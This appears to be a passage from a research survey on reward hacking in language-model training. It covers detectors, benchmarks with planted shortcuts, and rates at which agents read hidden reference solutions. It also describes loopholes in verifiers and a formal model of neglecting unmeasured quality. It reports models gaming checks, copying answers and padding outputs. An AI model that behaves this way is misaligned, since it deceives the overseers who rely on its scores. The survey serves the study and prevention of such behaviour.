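Moya, Thornley and Lin also prove that no monitor can find the wrong answers among those that pass from the training record alone. The record of prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients would be exactly the same if every passing answer were right. A monitor therefore needs further information or an assumption about what wrong answers look like.

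Wang, Joshi and colleagues assume that a shortcut takes less reasoning than a solution. Their detector, TRACE, cuts off the model's written reasoning at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and measures how early the answer passes. However, a model may also answer early because a question is easy. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026), which uses a related measure, treats early commitment as grounds for suspicion, not proof.

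GRIFT, the method of Wang, Pham and colleagues, computes how training on each response would change the model's parameters and uses this to sort the responses into two clusters. Someone then inspects 16 examples from each cluster to decide which cluster contains the hacking. In the experiments, language models inspected the examples.

The usual measure of a detector is its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that it flags. On multiple-choice logic questions, GRIFT scored about 80%, TRACE about 60%, and a language model that read the reasoning scored about 40%. On code, with a solution leaked in the prompt, they scored about 80%, 60% and 10% respectively.

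These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how common hacking was. If two thirds of the responses were hacks, a detector that flagged everything would also score 80%. The scores on the logic questions also depend on GPT-5's labels of which responses were hacks.

A training experiment gives better evidence. Wang, Pham and colleagues trained a model with leaked maths answers and stopped early, when 30.5% of its answers were right without help from the ID. They then trained it further on a selection of its own passing responses. This raised the figure to 37.1% when GRIFT selected the responses, 35.0% when TRACE did, and 32.0% when they were selected at random. All three results were well below the 48.4% the model reached when no answers leaked.

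### Environments with planted shortcuts

Detection is easier when the experimenter plants the shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated file system to 21 text games. Depending on the game, the file system contained a hidden solution, a bug in the game's code, or files about the opponent, and a program flagged any use of them. The 12 language models tested had hack rates from 8.5% to 28.5%, with an average of 17.2%. In further tests, most models hacked more often when the puzzles were harder. Forbidding hacking reduced it but did not stop it.

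Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the design to 89 terminal and coding tasks. They placed each task's reference solution and tests in a directory the agent could open, and logged every access. The table shows the share of runs in which an agent accessed these files.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the directory |
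|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The rates are a lower bound on hacking because agents may have found shortcuts that nobody planted. But the first column may overstate deliberate cheating, because a note in the directory explained what the files were for without forbidding agents to open them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read them and offered to start again.

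When an agent copies a reference solution, the code passes because it works. The same code written honestly would get the same score, so no feature of the code separates the two cases. The spurious-feature definition would have to treat the way an agent produced its answer as part of the answer to cover copying.

### Limited effort and unmeasured quality

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a general explanation of hacking that does not involve spurious features. Their main result starts from four premises:

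1. Quality has several dimensions, such as accuracy and completeness.
2. The evaluation measures fewer dimensions than quality has.
3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.

Wang and Huang conclude that the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured dimensions. They present their proposition as an instance of a result economists know from a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers with several tasks shift effort away from those that are hard to measure.

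In the model, the designer gives each dimension i a weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives each measured dimension a weight rᵢ. The agent acts as if the weights were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for measured dimensions and (1 − λ)wᵢ for unmeasured ones,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives its behaviour. Effort has diminishing returns in every dimension.

Suppose the designer values accuracy and completeness equally, the evaluation measures only accuracy, all the weights are 1, and quality in each dimension is the square root of effort. Total quality is highest when the agent splits its effort equally between the two. At λ = 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on accuracy, and total quality is 5% below the maximum. At λ = 0.9, it spends 99% on accuracy, and total quality is 23% below the maximum.

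Wang and Huang's proof that the loss is inevitable needs an additional condition, that the best plan puts some effort into every dimension. Suppose quality is log(1 + effort), the agent has one unit of effort, and the designer values accuracy three times as much as completeness. The best plan then puts all the effort into accuracy. The agent does the same, so there is no loss.

The second premise also needs care, because a single score can reward every dimension. Wang and Huang argue that an evaluator that outputs one score measures only one dimension, however complex it is inside. But if the score in the square-root example were accuracy plus completeness, an agent maximising it would split its effort equally, as the designer wants. The argument therefore depends on what the score leaves out rather than on the number of outputs.

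Leaving something out of an evaluation causes neglect only if attending to it competes with what the evaluation rewards. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested the checks used to grade agents in simulated apps and business software. In one task, the check gave full marks to a run that sent the same payment request twice. Abrich points out that the duplicate does not change the reward, so training would neither discourage nor encourage it.

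A check that leaves out more of the true reward does not always do more harm. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), a language model had to explain why a security rule allowed or blocked an action. The true reward, which a program could compute exactly, was high when the model cited all the relevant factors and no others. Trained with a check that did not penalise irrelevant factors, the model learned to cite more of them, and its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.692 while its score on the check was 0.974. Another check scored only the decision, not the reasons. Almost every answer passed it, so 137 of 150 training steps taught the model nothing, and its true reward ended at 0.714.

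### Whether coverage falls to zero as tools are added

Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation covers a shrinking share of quality as an agent gains tools. A fifth axiom carries this claim. It holds that T tools create at least

T + α × T(T − 1)/2

dimensions of quality, one for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact, where α is the fixed share of pairs that do. If covering each dimension costs at least some minimum amount, and the evaluation budget grows more slowly than T², the share covered tends to zero.

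The condition on the budget does not follow from the axioms. Wang and Huang defend it as the normal case because adding a tool takes little effort, while testing it with every existing tool takes more effort as the number of tools grows. But coverage may not start to decline until there are many tools. If α is 0.1 and developers can run ten checks per tool, they can cover everything up to 181 tools, and 20% at 1,000 tools.

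The fixed α is harder to defend. Wang and Huang reject α = 0, arguing that tools which never interact would be no more useful together than apart. But if each new tool interacted with only five others, tools would still be useful together, the number of dimensions would grow in proportion to T, and a budget that grew at the same rate could keep up.

One check can also cover many dimensions. A test that only the user's requested changes were made would catch side effects of any combination of tools, including combinations nobody had thought of. But the test has to work. The business software in Abrich's study had a script to detect changes to other fields in a form, but submitting the form erased the script's record.

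Finally, coverage is a count of dimensions, and the ones left out may matter little. Wang and Huang infer that distortion grows as coverage falls, but their first proposition shows only that some distortion exists.

### Omitted causal features and included spurious ones

In the earlier example, where the true reward is accuracy plus completeness, a score can differ from the true reward by adding something irrelevant or by leaving out accuracy or completeness.

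| | Spurious feature included | Causal feature omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Accuracy + completeness + length | Accuracy |
| How a policy exploits it | Pads its answers | Neglects completeness |
| Pairs of answers that reveal the fault | Equal true reward, different scores | Equal scores, different true reward |
| Repair | Remove length from the score | Measure completeness |

A score can reward a spurious feature and also omit a feature that matters. Removing length from accuracy + length would fix only the first fault. Tie training has the same limit because it uses pairs with equal true reward. To correct an omission, a developer needs pairs in which one answer is better but the score rates both equally.

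In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for a general rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models listed each train's direction instead, which passed because the check did not require a general rule. Helff and colleagues repaired this omission with a stricter check that renames the trains before applying the rule, so a general rule still works but a list fails. They trained two copies of a model, one with each check. The copy trained with the original check increasingly gave answers that failed after renaming, while the copy trained with the stricter check hardly ever did.

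When nobody can write a complete check, people can audit some of the answers that pass an incomplete one. Moya, Thornley and Lin use such audits to steer training away from wrong answers without slowing the rise in the pass rate. In the digit task, auditing every passing answer raised correctness from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. Their theorem assumes that the audits include every passing wrong answer the policy might give, so it does not cover the 95.2% result.
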